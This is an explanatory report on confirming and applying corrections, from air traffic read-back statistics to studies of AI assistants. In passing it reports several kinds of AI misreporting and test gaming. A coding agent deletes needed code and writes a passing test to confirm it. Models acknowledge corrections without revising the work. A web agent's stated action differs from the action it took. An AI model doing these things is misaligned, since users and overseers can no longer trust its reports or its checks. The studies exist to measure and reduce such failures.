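Let m be the chance that the receiver misunderstands a message, s the chance that the read-back reveals the misunderstanding, and n the chance that the sender then notices and corrects it. The sender can correct the misunderstanding only if the read-back reveals it and the sender notices, which has a chance of s × n. The chance that a message leaves an uncorrected misunderstanding is therefore

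m × (1 − s × n).

Suppose receivers misunderstand 5 per cent of 1,000 messages, read-back reveals 80 per cent of those misunderstandings, and senders correct 60 per cent of the ones revealed, as on the approach-control tapes of the 1990s. Receivers then misunderstand 50 messages, read-back reveals 40 of those misunderstandings, and senders correct 24. The other 26, slightly more than half, remain uncorrected. The table keeps the same 50 misunderstandings and uses illustrative values for the other two rates.

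| Situation | s | n | Misunderstandings left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No read-back | 0 | – | 50 |
| The example above | 0.8 | 0.6 | 26 |
| Read-back reveals every misunderstanding | 1.0 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Sender catches everything revealed | 0.8 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Sender barely listens | 0.8 | 0.2 | 42 |
| Receiver mostly copies the sender's words | 0.1 | 1.0 | 45 |

Because the formula multiplies s by n, a very low value of either makes the other almost irrelevant. A read-back that merely copies the message is of little use even to a perfectly attentive sender, and a sender who ignores the read-back gains nothing from what it reveals.

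The tape studies give n and m × s, the share of messages that pilots misunderstood and read back wrongly (leaving aside slips of the tongue by pilots who had understood). They can't give m or s separately, because the tapes don't reveal when a pilot misunderstands an instruction but repeats it correctly. The formula also leaves out the sender's own slips and assumes that the receiver understands the sender's correction. The value of m may also depend on the routine, because, according to Cardosi, some pilots who are unsure of an instruction read back their best guess and hope that the controller will correct it.

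A count of caught errors gives even less information. In the laboratory telephone study, callers caught 29 errors in 822 calls, so 822 × m × s × n = 29. If the callers noticed 90 per cent of the wrong repetitions, there were about 32 and they missed 3. If they noticed 60 per cent, there were about 48 and they missed 19. If they noticed 30 per cent, there were about 97 and they missed 68. All three possibilities fit the published count, and to tell them apart, someone other than the caller would have had to check the calls, as the analysts did with the control tower tapes.

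Most of the wrong read-backs that controllers leave uncorrected do no harm. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* that one in 163,000 leads to an aircraft being on a runway without permission. That probably understates the risk per error, because they assume one wrong read-back an hour on each of two frequencies at 500 towers, day and night. Cardosi's runway controllers heard only 19 in 48 hours, even though those recordings left out the quietest periods. If errors are rarer than assumed, each one is more likely to put an aircraft on a runway without permission. The risk would still be small, partly because controllers also watch the aircraft.

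### Automatic read-back monitors

Software that listens to both speakers could catch some of the errors that controllers miss. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) describes such a monitor, built on a language model that accepts audio as well as text. When the software detects the end of a stretch of speech, the model transcribes it, labels the speaker as controller or pilot, and extracts the call sign (the name of the flight), the command and the value, which the software stores. When the pilot replies, the software retrieves the recent instruction with the same call sign and command and compares the values.

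In one of Chung's two worked cases, a controller tells easy 6941 to descend to flight level 110, about 11,000 feet, and the pilot reads back 130. The call signs match and "descending" corresponds to "descend", but the flight levels differ, so the monitor flags an error. In the other case, the pilot leaves out the airline's name and the word "contact" but repeats the radio frequency correctly. The monitor should not flag an error here, though a strict word-for-word comparison would.

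A mistake at any step can spoil the comparison. On real recordings with Czech-accented speech, Chung reports a word error rate of 16.7 per cent. The model identified the speaker correctly 96.6 per cent of the time. In a separate test of extraction, it got every call sign, command and value right in 21 of 56 samples. Its F1 score, which combines missed and spurious items and has a maximum of 1, was 0.955 for call signs but only 0.667 for commands and 0.674 for values. The monitor most needs to get values right. Chung attributes much of this to inconsistent labels in the test data, such as one that required "at one four knots" where the model gave "one four knots". That may be fair, but two worked cases are too few to show how many wrong read-backs the monitor would catch. In an earlier comparison that Chung cites, people judged read-backs correctly 95.6 per cent of the time and an automatic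 system 59.9 per cent.

*SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the comparison step by itself, using transcripts of Chinese radio traffic prepared by trained controllers. A small classifier first proposes a label for each exchange: correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard or not a read-back at all. A larger language model then takes that proposal and similar labelled examples, identifies the intention and key values in each utterance, and chooses the final label. The final label was right for 91 per cent of 1,140 exchanges. Simple matching rules were right for about 26 per cent, because pilots legitimately shorten and reorder what they repeat.

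Wrong values were the hardest errors to find. The small classifier recognised 72 per cent of the incorrect read-backs, and the larger model recognised 91 per cent. In one example, a controller assigned a heading of 330 and the pilot read back 30. The small classifier accepted this, probably because the two sentences were otherwise alike, but the larger model caught it. Deng and colleagues also had the system produce a corrected read-back by repeating the controller's instruction with the call sign moved to the end. This worked for every incomplete read-back but only 94.7 per cent of incorrect ones, because the system cannot correct an error it has not flagged.

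These figures may not hold in a working control room. Real errors are too rare to collect in large numbers, so Deng and colleagues made most of theirs by altering correct read-backs. About 44 per cent of the test exchanges contained a fault, whereas in live traffic the share might be 1 per cent. At that rate, a monitor that caught 95 per cent of wrong read-backs and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of correct ones would raise 95 true alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 read-backs, and controllers would soon learn to expect alarms to be false.

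A monitor also needs a rule for which differences should trigger an alarm. Chen and colleagues examined 150 exchanges at New York's Kennedy airport and found differences that controllers had reasonably ignored. One pilot left out the direction of a turn, perhaps because only one direction made sense. Ten retired controllers who advised on the design wanted the screen to show exactly how the instruction and the read-back differed. They also liked the idea of briefly delaying any alarm so that the controller could correct the error first.

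### Reading an assistant's restatement

A user who corrects an AI assistant is in the controller's position. Given the table's figures, a user who skims and catches only a fifth of the visible misunderstandings is left with 42 of the 50 misunderstandings, hardly better than with no restatement.

Text has some advantages over radio because the user can read it twice and at any speed. Cardosi and colleagues expected similar benefits from sending instructions to pilots as text, but warned that people could still misread a message, for example by transposing numbers. The aviation studies did not test people reading a chat window, so how often users miss a wrong restatement is still unknown. They probably miss it often, because if most restatements are right and sound like the user's own words, the user will expect the next one to be right too.

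Controllers corrected fewer than 2 per cent of the omissions in read-backs on the 2006 tapes, often with good reason, because the missing word was clear from the situation. In the discount example, a user who checks only the words on the screen will approve "New customers get 12 per cent from now on", although it leaves out existing customers. To catch the omission, the user has to decide beforehand what the restatement must cover (the rate, who gets it, who doesn't and when it starts) and look for each item.

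The user's own mistakes need a different check. If the user types 21 per cent instead of 12, the assistant may restate 21 accurately, and the user may misread it as 12. Neither the user nor an automatic monitor can find this mistake by comparing the restatement with the message, so the user has to check the figure against the company's price policy or another source that predates the message.

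## Ways an AI assistant can confirm a correction before acting

Users can check only what the assistant shows them, so the form of a confirmation determines which misunderstandings they can catch. The table gives six possible replies to the discount correction, "The discount is 12 per cent, not 15, for new customers only. Use that from now on."

| Form | Example reply | What it can expose | What it can hide |
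|---|---|---|---|
| Bare acknowledgement | "Understood." | Nothing about the content | Every misunderstanding |
| Verbatim repetition | "12 per cent, not 15, for new customers only, from now on." | Missing or altered words | What the assistant takes the words to mean |
| Paraphrase | "New customers get 12 per cent and existing customers stay at 15." | A wrong reading, as here | Anything the paraphrase leaves out |
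| Statement of changes | "I'll change this draft and use the new rule for later quotes. I won't touch quotes already sent." | A wrong idea of which work the correction covers | Affected files the assistant has not found |
| Clarifying question | "Do existing customers get a discount?" | A doubt the assistant has recognised | A misreading it has not recognised |
| Preview of the edit | "Discount: 15% → 12%. Total: £2,040 → £2,112." | Wrong figures or unwanted edits in this quote | How the rule will apply to other quotes |

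### Paraphrases, questions and previews

The user wants existing customers to pay the list price. The paraphrase in the table is wrong, but it is useful because it lets the user see at once that the assistant has taken the other reading.

A paraphrase that doesn't mention existing customers fits both readings of the rule, but a worked example makes the assistant choose one. The assistant could add that an existing customer who buys £2,000 of goods will pay £2,400 including tax. Under the other reading, the customer would pay £2,040. Someone who knows the business can spot a wrong price without analysing the rule's wording.

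Assistants sometimes paraphrase incorrectly. *Helping the Helper* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on 48 queries about older adults' technology problems. The model asked follow-up questions and then rephrased the original queries, 68.8 per cent of them correctly. Those queries were probably harder to interpret than a one-line correction, and a newer model would probably do better. A wrong paraphrase helps only if the user checks it and notices the error.

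A statement of changes also lists what the assistant will leave alone. Without that list, a user who reads "I'll apply 12 per cent from now on" may not think about yesterday's unsigned quote. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, applies a similar standard. Its reviewers check whether the agent told the user what the error was before correcting it, whether the user then explicitly agreed, and whether the agent made any other change without agreement. They count only the user's own words as consent, so silence after "I'll go ahead and update the quotes" would not qualify.

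A clarifying question is shorter and has the user supply a fact instead of finding a fault. But the assistant has to recognise that it is unsure, and one that has confidently settled on the wrong reading has no reason to ask. A badly framed question can also leave out the right answer. If the assistant asks "Should existing customers stay at 15 per cent or move to 12?" and neither is right, a hurried user might still pick one.

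Unnecessary questions can also do harm. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), on errors in speech recognition, includes a case in which the software had correctly transcribed the speaker's ungrammatical words, "There something like that". It prompted for the words again anyway, received the reply "There's something like that", and replaced the correct transcript with a wrong one.

Questions seem to help most when the assistant lacks information that only the user has. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, that asks different questions depending on why it misheard. If the sound is poor, it asks the speaker to repeat the words, and if a word is unfamiliar, it may ask for the spelling. Up to three rounds of questions cut word errors by as much as 31 per cent, although a language model played the user. On clear recordings of people reading aloud, a single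 automatic correction with no questions did about as well. Similarly, an assistant can work out that the tax must change with the discount, but only the user knows what the company offers its existing customers.

A preview shows the edit itself, so it can reveal that the assistant changed the rate but not the total. It does little to resolve the ambiguity in this correction, because the open draft is for a new customer and the preview looks the same whichever way the assistant reads the correction.

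The preview has to come from the pending edit, not from the model's description of it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate websites, found that the most common fault was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it took. One agent listed a click on 4 July as a start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

For the discount, a good confirmation could combine several forms in two sentences: "New customers get 12 per cent and existing customers pay the list price, starting with this draft (new total £2,112). I won't change quotes already sent." For a misspelled name, showing the corrected spelling is enough.

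### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of telephone systems faced a related choice between explicit and implicit confirmation in the 1990s, when speech recognition was poor. With explicit confirmation, the system asks the user to approve a value before going on, as in "You want 12 per cent, yes?" With implicit confirmation, it uses the value in its next question and relies on the user to object if it is wrong. For example, an assistant preparing the quote might ask, "What delivery date should I put on the quote with the 12 per cent discount?"

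Danieli and Gerbino's *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* reports two 1993 trials of an Italian train-timetable service. Callers used two versions of its dialogue software. One asked for a yes or no on each item, and the other mostly confirmed items implicitly.

| Trial | Confirmation | Callers got the information | Average turns | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
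| Members of the public | Explicit | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s |
| | Mostly implicit | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s |
| Laboratory staff | Explicit | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s |
| | Mostly implicit | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s |

Explicit confirmation succeeded more often but took nearly twice as many turns. The two versions also differed in other ways, so these results can't be attributed to confirmation alone. The explicit version made more use of context to interpret replies, and it also answered questions about fares and services, which lengthened its calls. The other version referred the caller to a human operator after three failed requests for repetition.

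Implicit confirmation is harder for the user to respond to when the value is wrong. In one call, the system misheard Milano as Merano and asked what time the caller wanted to leave Merano for Rome. The caller had to reject Merano, give the right city and answer the question in one reply. According to *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication*, callers who object in this way may expect the system to fix the mistake before it asks for anything new.

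Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, counted how often users let a wrong value pass in 449 sessions with RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. When RoomLine asked explicitly about a wrong value, users failed to correct it in 29 of 279 cases (10 per cent). When it confirmed a wrong value implicitly, they failed to correct it straight away in 118 of 229 cases (52 per cent). The two sets of errors were not fully comparable, because RoomLine usually reserved explicit questions for values it was less sure of.

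Many of those users were ignoring errors that did not matter to them. For example, someone who needs any room on Friday morning can ignore a mistaken request for a whiteboard. The users corrected 49 of the 118 errors later in the call, and 47 of those would have spoiled the booking. They left only 14 errors that mattered uncorrected.

This strategy is riskier with a lasting correction. A user preparing a quote for a new customer has no immediate reason to object to a wrong rule about existing customers, because today's quote will be right anyway. If the assistant stores the rule, it will misquote existing customers later, when nobody is looking at the confirmation.

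The telephone systems also confirmed the value, which was what they were most likely to get wrong. An assistant reading typed text is least likely to misread the value, so asking explicitly about existing customers would be a better use of the user's attention than asking "You want 12 per cent, yes?"

### When to stop and ask

Agents that carry out long tasks often report back only at the end. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use three commercial or open-source agents for tasks such as booking travel and entering invoices in a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked confirming only at the end. They did not want to approve every step either, and one said "I'd rather do it myself" than do that.

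When a result looked wrong, people usually read the agent's record from the start until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the later steps. Zhou and colleagues call this pattern confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo, and they built a model for timing the agent's questions to minimise the total time.

Suppose the user has checked everything up to step i and the agent will next ask after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

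time to confirm step j
\+ P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × expected time from j onwards
\+ the sum, over each possible first wrong step m, of P(first error is at m) × (time to find and correct the error + time to redo steps m to j + expected time from m−1 onwards).

The program works backwards from the end of the task and, for each starting point, picks the value of j with the lowest total. Checking more often adds confirmation time but leaves less work to search and redo.

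A simpler calculation shows that a check saves much less time when the agent is more accurate. In the shopping task that Zhou and colleagues used to test the model, an agent took eight steps, got each right with a probability of 0.875 and needed 20 seconds to redo a step. The chance of an error in the first four steps is 1 − 0.875⁴, or 41 per cent. If there is an error, a check at the halfway point saves the agent from redoing the last four steps, which takes 80 seconds. The average saving is 0.41 × 80, or 33 seconds, so the check is worthwhile if it takes the user less time than that. If the agent gets 99 per cent of steps right, the average saving drops to about 3 seconds. This leaves out the time the user saves in finding the error.

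Zhou and colleagues tested the full model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks at the times the model chose and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Each check also took 38 per cent less time on average, because there was less to review.

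Scheduled checks reduced the time taken by about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when it came late. Misunderstanding a correction is the earliest possible error, since the agent carries it into every later step. This is a reason to confirm what a correction means before the agent starts, even if it then works without interruption.

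The test probably overstates the savings for a good current agent. Zhou and colleagues put an error in six of each person's seven tasks, whereas the accuracy rates in their model imply errors in about two tasks out of three. They set those rates to match agents that completed about 30 per cent of long tasks, and newer agents are much more reliable. Their model also counts only time. Sending a customer the wrong discount may do far more harm than the loss of a few minutes redoing the quote, so Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

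The model also assumes that people recognise an error when they reach it, but in 5 of the 40 sessions with real agents, participants missed a mistake.

### How being asked affects later checking

A clarifying question can improve the assistant's answer but also make the user read it less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people in *Is That Clear?*. Each person used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For each decision, half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half got a recommendation straight away.

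Two of the three recommendations broke a requirement that the participant could see on the screen. In the smart-lock case, the buyer needed the lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the buyer preferred to install it themselves, follow that preference correctly, and then recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
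| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations in which the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% |

The differences in time and acceptance were statistically significant, but the difference in naming the fault was not. Clarifying questions made people more willing to accept both good and bad recommendations. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so the questions barely changed how well people could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

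Participants who had answered questions felt the assistant understood their needs better, and they saw less need to double-check its work. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly from the other group's. They seem to have treated the task as settled without coming to see the assistant as more reliable.

People accepted 60 per cent of recommendations with a fault in a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 per cent when the fault was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiment cannot separate. Answering a question may make the matter feel settled, or people may like a recommendation that visibly follows their own choice.

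The participants were stating preferences in invented situations, not correcting an assistant's mistake in their own work. Someone who has just caught an error may be more suspicious. But a user who has answered "No, existing customers pay the list price" could easily see that rule in the next draft and overlook a total that is still £2,040. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant run extra checks itself on the topics it has asked about. They also suggest prompting the user to compare the result with a particular requirement, which takes more thought than responding to another request for approval.

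### The missing trial of read-back

A limited search found no controlled test of whether an AI assistant makes fewer errors applying typed corrections when it reads them back first. The nearest test, *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026), used voice agents that telephoned simulated callers to collect details such as names, email addresses and dates. In half of the calls, the agent decided for itself how to verify what it heard. In matching calls, its instructions required it to spell or read back each value, correct it and get confirmation.

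The routine raised the share of calls that ended with an exactly correct record by 15 to 37 percentage points, depending on the agent, and added 21 to 28 seconds per call. Ray and Barres tested the routine as a whole, so the gain from read-back alone is unknown. A matching text-based agent completed all 200 tasks. This suggests that the routine mainly compensated for mishearing, which is rarely a problem with typed corrections.

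The calls without the prescribed routine also show that catching an error may not be enough. When an agent recorded a wrong value and read it back without asking for a spelling, the final record was right only 26 per cent of the time. The simulated callers always corrected a wrong read-back, but agents often repeated the error or invented a new value. The earlier formula for surviving misunderstandings assumed that the receiver understands the sender's correction. If the receiver understands it only with probability r, the formula becomes m × (1 − s × n × r). In the earlier example, where senders noticed 24 of 50 misunderstandings, an r of one half means that only 12 are resolved and 38 survive.

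Research on database tools comes closer to testing paraphrases and previews. These tools turn a question in ordinary language into a formal query, which the user should check before relying on the answer. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) describes a 30-person study of SQLucid, which explains the query in plain language, highlights the matching parts and lets the user edit them. People completed 85 per cent of tasks correctly with SQLucid, 67 per cent with a tool that broke the query into steps and 56 per cent with one that asked them to confirm parts of it. But in another experiment the paper describes, people were not significantly faster or more accurate with explanations, diagrams or a clarifying dialogue than when they edited the query directly. The dialogue was the least popular option and often introduced new errors.

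To fill the gap, researchers could give participants realistic work, such as a set of quotes, and a private brief that states exactly what each correction should achieve. Participants would correct the assistant in their own words. The assistant would respond to each correction in one of four randomly assigned forms: a bare acknowledgement, a verbatim repetition, a paraphrase with a worked case, or a preview. It would always wait for the participant's reply before acting. Assessors who did not know which form the assistant had used would compare the finished files with the brief. A correction would count as applied only if the value, the scope and every dependent figure were right and nothing else had changed.

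The experiment also needs a group in which the assistant writes the paraphrase but the participant sees only "Understood". A restatement could help because the user can check it, but it also becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next output, which might improve the work even if nobody reads it. Comparing this group with the one that sees the paraphrase would isolate the effect of the user's check.

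A test should include both ambiguous and clear corrections, so that researchers can also evaluate when the assistant asks clarifying questions. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) defines two measures for this. Confirmation precision is the share of the assistant's questions that were necessary, and confirmation recall is the share of necessary questions that it asked. If 20 of 100 corrections are ambiguous and the assistant asks about 30, including 15 of the ambiguous ones, its precision is 50 per cent and its recall is 75 per cent. Asking every time would raise recall to 100 per cent but cut precision to 20 per cent.

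If read-back halved the share of badly applied corrections from 10 to 5 per cent, the researchers would need about 435 corrections in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each participant made several corrections, because one careless reader could account for many of the failures. They should also record how long participants spend checking the finished work, since people who have approved a good paraphrase may check it less.

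## Why an acknowledged correction may leave the work unchanged

Confirming a correction before acting can settle what the correction means, but the assistant still has to apply it, usually to work it has already started under the old assumption. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this step and found that language models sometimes acknowledge a correction and then produce work that still follows the mistaken assumption.

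Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and gives the memo an upbeat, strategic tone. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a software rollout failed. The assistant adds the causes and remedies, but the memo still plays down the failure and is vague about the technical details. Lin and colleagues call these traces of the first interpretation "old-hypothesis contamination", or residue.

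Residue can be in wording, meaning or structure. In the discount example, the phrase "your 15 per cent discount" in the covering email would be wording residue, and a search would find it. A price spreadsheet that gives every customer some discount would be structural residue. The assistant could change every 15 to 12 and leave that structure in place.

### Early commitment to one reading

Each test was a short dialogue. The user's first message was deliberately ambiguous, and a later message resolved the ambiguity. The model then wrote its final answer, and a judge model assessed whether the answer met the clarified request and how much of the abandoned interpretation remained. The main set had 290 tasks in writing, planning and coding. A coding task, for example, might not specify what kind of data a function should accept. Lin and colleagues ran about 7,000 trials on two Google models,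 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

They explain the failures as "early posterior collapse". A posterior is the probability of each possible reading, given everything the user has written so far. Bayes' rule describes how a clarification should change it:

P(reading, given the clarification) ∝ P(clarification, given the reading) × P(reading beforehand).

Suppose an assistant is choosing between two readings of the discount rule. In the first, existing customers stay at 15 per cent, and in the second, they pay the list price. The user adds a remark that is 49 times as likely to come from someone who means the second. If the assistant had considered the two readings equally probable, the second becomes 98 per cent probable. If it had already put 99 per cent on the first, the same remark raises the second only to 33 per cent. If it had put 100 per cent on the first, no remark can change that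 probability.

Lin and colleagues argue that models behave as if they had settled on one interpretation before the user gave them reason to. They infer this from the finished answers and did not measure probabilities inside the models, so their account describes the behaviour but does not establish the mechanism behind it.

If the account is right, the order of the messages should matter even when their content is the same. Lin and colleagues compared three versions of each task.

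| Version of the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, success | Gemini 2.5 Flash, success |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarified first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Both models did worst when the ambiguous message came first. A simple preference for recent text would have had the opposite effect, because the clarification came last in that version. Lin and colleagues don't rule out other effects of order. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) also points to the models' own earlier output, tracing more than 70 to 90 per cent of errors in long conversations to earlier replies that were misleading or wrong.

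The type of work made a large difference. When the ambiguous message came first, models succeeded on 69.3 per cent of writing tasks, 37.5 per cent of planning tasks and 24.4 per cent of coding tasks. The coding tasks may have been harder, but they also had about twice as much residue as the writing tasks (an average score of 0.256, against 0.125). A writer can often fix a wrong assumption about the audience by rewording a few sentences, but a wrong assumption in a program can affect the inputs, the data format and the order of the steps. A price quote is more like the program, because several of its figures depend on the discount.

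### Acknowledging and revising

Lin and colleagues also counted how often the models acknowledged the clarification in words and how often they changed what they did.

| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Average residue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | 0.213 |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | 0.164 |
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | 0.149 |

In coding, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5 per cent of answers and revised the work in 86.4 per cent. At least 7.1 per cent of the answers, the difference between the two, must therefore have acknowledged the correction without revising the work. The share is at most 13.6 per cent, because the models revised the work in all the rest. So between about 8 and 15 per cent of the acknowledged coding corrections led to no revision.

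In writing tasks, by contrast, at least 10.3 per cent of the answers followed the correction without mentioning it, so a missing "Understood" doesn't mean the assistant ignored the message. Acknowledgement is a poor guide in both directions to whether a correction was applied, although the gap between acknowledging and revising is modest. Over all tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged corrections slightly more often than it revised its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse.

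"Revised" is also a low standard, because it means only that the model's behaviour changed after the clarification. The low success rate in coding suggests that many revised answers were still wrong.

A model can also acknowledge a problem in its text without fixing it in its code. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked models to write programs that predict risk, for example the risk to a child if social workers do not investigate a report. The historical records include children whom social workers did investigate and help, so a program that learns from all the records can underestimate the risk. In 57 per cent of the child-welfare responses from the newest models (86 of 150), the model recognised this problem in the accompanying text but did not deal with it in the code. Nobody had corrected these models, so the result is only analogous to a correction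 that is acknowledged but not applied. When the instructions spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100 per cent of the programs were right.

The figures from Lin and colleagues have limits. Gemini 2.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and both models come from one company. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, so it graded some of its own answers. Lin and colleagues point out that structural residue in code is especially hard to score.

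### Replaced instructions in newer models

Newer models also have trouble with instructions that the user has replaced, though how much trouble varies greatly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested this within a single message. In one version of a shopping problem, the user asks for the price of two bags. In another, the user asks for four, then changes the number to two. The right answer to both is $150. Across eight models and four kinds of task, accuracy fell from 90.9 per cent when the message gave only the final request to 85.1 per cent when it also contained the old one. The models had not yet written anything, so commitment to an earlier draft can't explain this loss.

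Spreading a task over several messages cut accuracy sharply, to 55.4 per cent, even when the user changed nothing. An accepted change cut it further, to 49.9 per cent. When a model got a task right without the change and wrong with it, the replaced requirement was visible in 31 per cent of the wrong answers, and in 48 per cent of those to maths problems. The figure may be higher for maths because a new number can make several later results out of date, as the new discount does in the quote.

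The averages hide large differences between models. In all four kinds of task, Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well after an accepted change as without one. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93 per cent in coding either way, but its maths score fell from 76.7 to 64.1 per cent after an accepted change.

A single clear correction seems easy to apply. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* that revising two details lowered GPT 5.5's score on school maths problems only from 99 to 97 per cent. Its score on software repairs was slightly higher with the revisions (90 per cent) than without them (86 per cent). When the conversation combined two revisions with two newly disclosed details and two changes of task, the maths score fell to 80.5 per cent.

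Many corrections in one conversation can hurt the final result much more. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users replaced some requirements and withdrew others before asking for a final answer. In the hardest version, Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.4 per cent of 125 tasks, compared with 59.2 per cent when it received the final request directly. GPT-5.4 fell from 60.8 to 22.4 per cent. Conversation length explained little of the drop. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.778 for a direct request, 0.734 for a conversation padded with messages that changed nothing, and 0.469 for an equally long conversation with real changes.

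The models often left out a requirement that the user had deleted. When the user had replaced a value in a tool-use task, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place. In the discount example, this would be like entering 12 in the sales tax field. A user who searched the quote would find "12 per cent" and, if the assistant had also removed the old rate, no leftover 15.

Corrections can also change the program a coding agent writes, even when the final requirements are identical. *SpecPath* (2026) examined 100 cases in which an agent succeeded when given the specification directly. In 35 of them, the agent failed on at least one revision history that led to the same specification. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so some of those failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

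### Ignored, damaging and incomplete corrections

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways feedback in a conversation goes wrong. The model may ignore it and repeat the mistake, apply it but damage something that was already right, or apply it in one place and make new errors in the steps that follow. In the quote, these failures would appear as a discount still at 15 per cent, a correct discount with an altered delivery date, and a correct discount with a wrong total.

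Choi and colleagues tested how models apply feedback on logic puzzles, each a grid with one right value for every cell. After each answer, the feedback identified up to four wrong cells and gave the right values, as in "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". The researchers counted how many of the listed cells the model corrected, how many of the already correct cells it kept, and how many of the other wrong cells it fixed by working out what the feedback implied. Three small open models kept more than 90 per cent of the correct cells. They became worse at applying the feedback as the conversation went on, and eventually fixed fewer than 10 per cent of the wrong cells that the feedback had not listed.

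The conversation history was partly responsible. When Choi and colleagues cut it to the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback, two of the three models got better at fixing unnamed cells in later rounds, but the models also kept fewer correct cells. Choi and colleagues suggest that a long history leads models to copy earlier content, whether it is right or wrong.

Models from the largest companies also repeat answers they should have dropped. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) gave models successive clues about a video. When a new clue contradicted the previous answer, four leading commercial models repeated that answer 14.7 to 29.4 per cent of the time, compared with 29 to 65 per cent for 14 open models. The models had to notice the contradiction themselves, which is harder than reading an explicit correction such as "the discount is 12 per cent, not 15".

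Coding agents can damage work that was already right. *RepoClean* (2026) asked agents to remove obsolete code from software projects. One agent deleted a part that the program still needed, then wrote a passing test to check that the part was gone. All seven models in the study broke something that had worked before.

Incomplete repairs are common when a project has many requirements. According to *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents added newly requested behaviour correctly on the first attempt 77.3 per cent of the time. But when a stage failed its checks and the agent received a report of the failure, the agent fully corrected the stage within two more attempts only 15.4 per cent of the time. Of the individual repairs that worked, 20.9 per cent left another stated requirement unmet. A user who checks only the item in the latest correction would accept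 those repairs.

### How much detail the user gives

Users can tell an assistant how to fix a mistake, describe the problem, or write only "that's wrong". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared the three. They took good answers to difficult questions, mostly about coding and maths, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert one error into each. In one example, it removed the condition that limited a database deletion to inactive accounts. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the faulty answers.

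| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error | Qwen3-8B fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More specific feedback helped both models, especially the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Gemini 3 Flash found most of the errors without help, because anyone who knew the subject could see them. It can't work out a company's discount policy from the quote in the same way. Even when the feedback spelled out the fix, Gemini 3 Flash left about 1 error in 23 uncorrected.

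With real feedback from users' conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89 per cent of the problems, compared with 70 per cent without it. Qwen3-8B resolved 53 per cent with the feedback and 26 per cent without it. These rates are less certain because the model that judged whether each problem was resolved agreed poorly with humans on the real feedback (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), though it agreed well with them on the inserted errors (0.81).

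Judges did badly when asked only to pick the better of two answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the problem only when it saw the feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, preferred the fixed answer in 54.6 per cent of the cases with inserted errors and 34 per cent of those with real feedback. It often favoured changes of style over changes of substance. A person who skims a polished new draft could make the same mistake, so looking for the specific error is safer than asking whether the draft has improved.

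*Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models resisted feedback. It tested whether the models' confidence, their familiarity with the data or the complexity of the reasoning caused the resistance. None of these explained it, and the cause remained unknown.

### Editing the text in place

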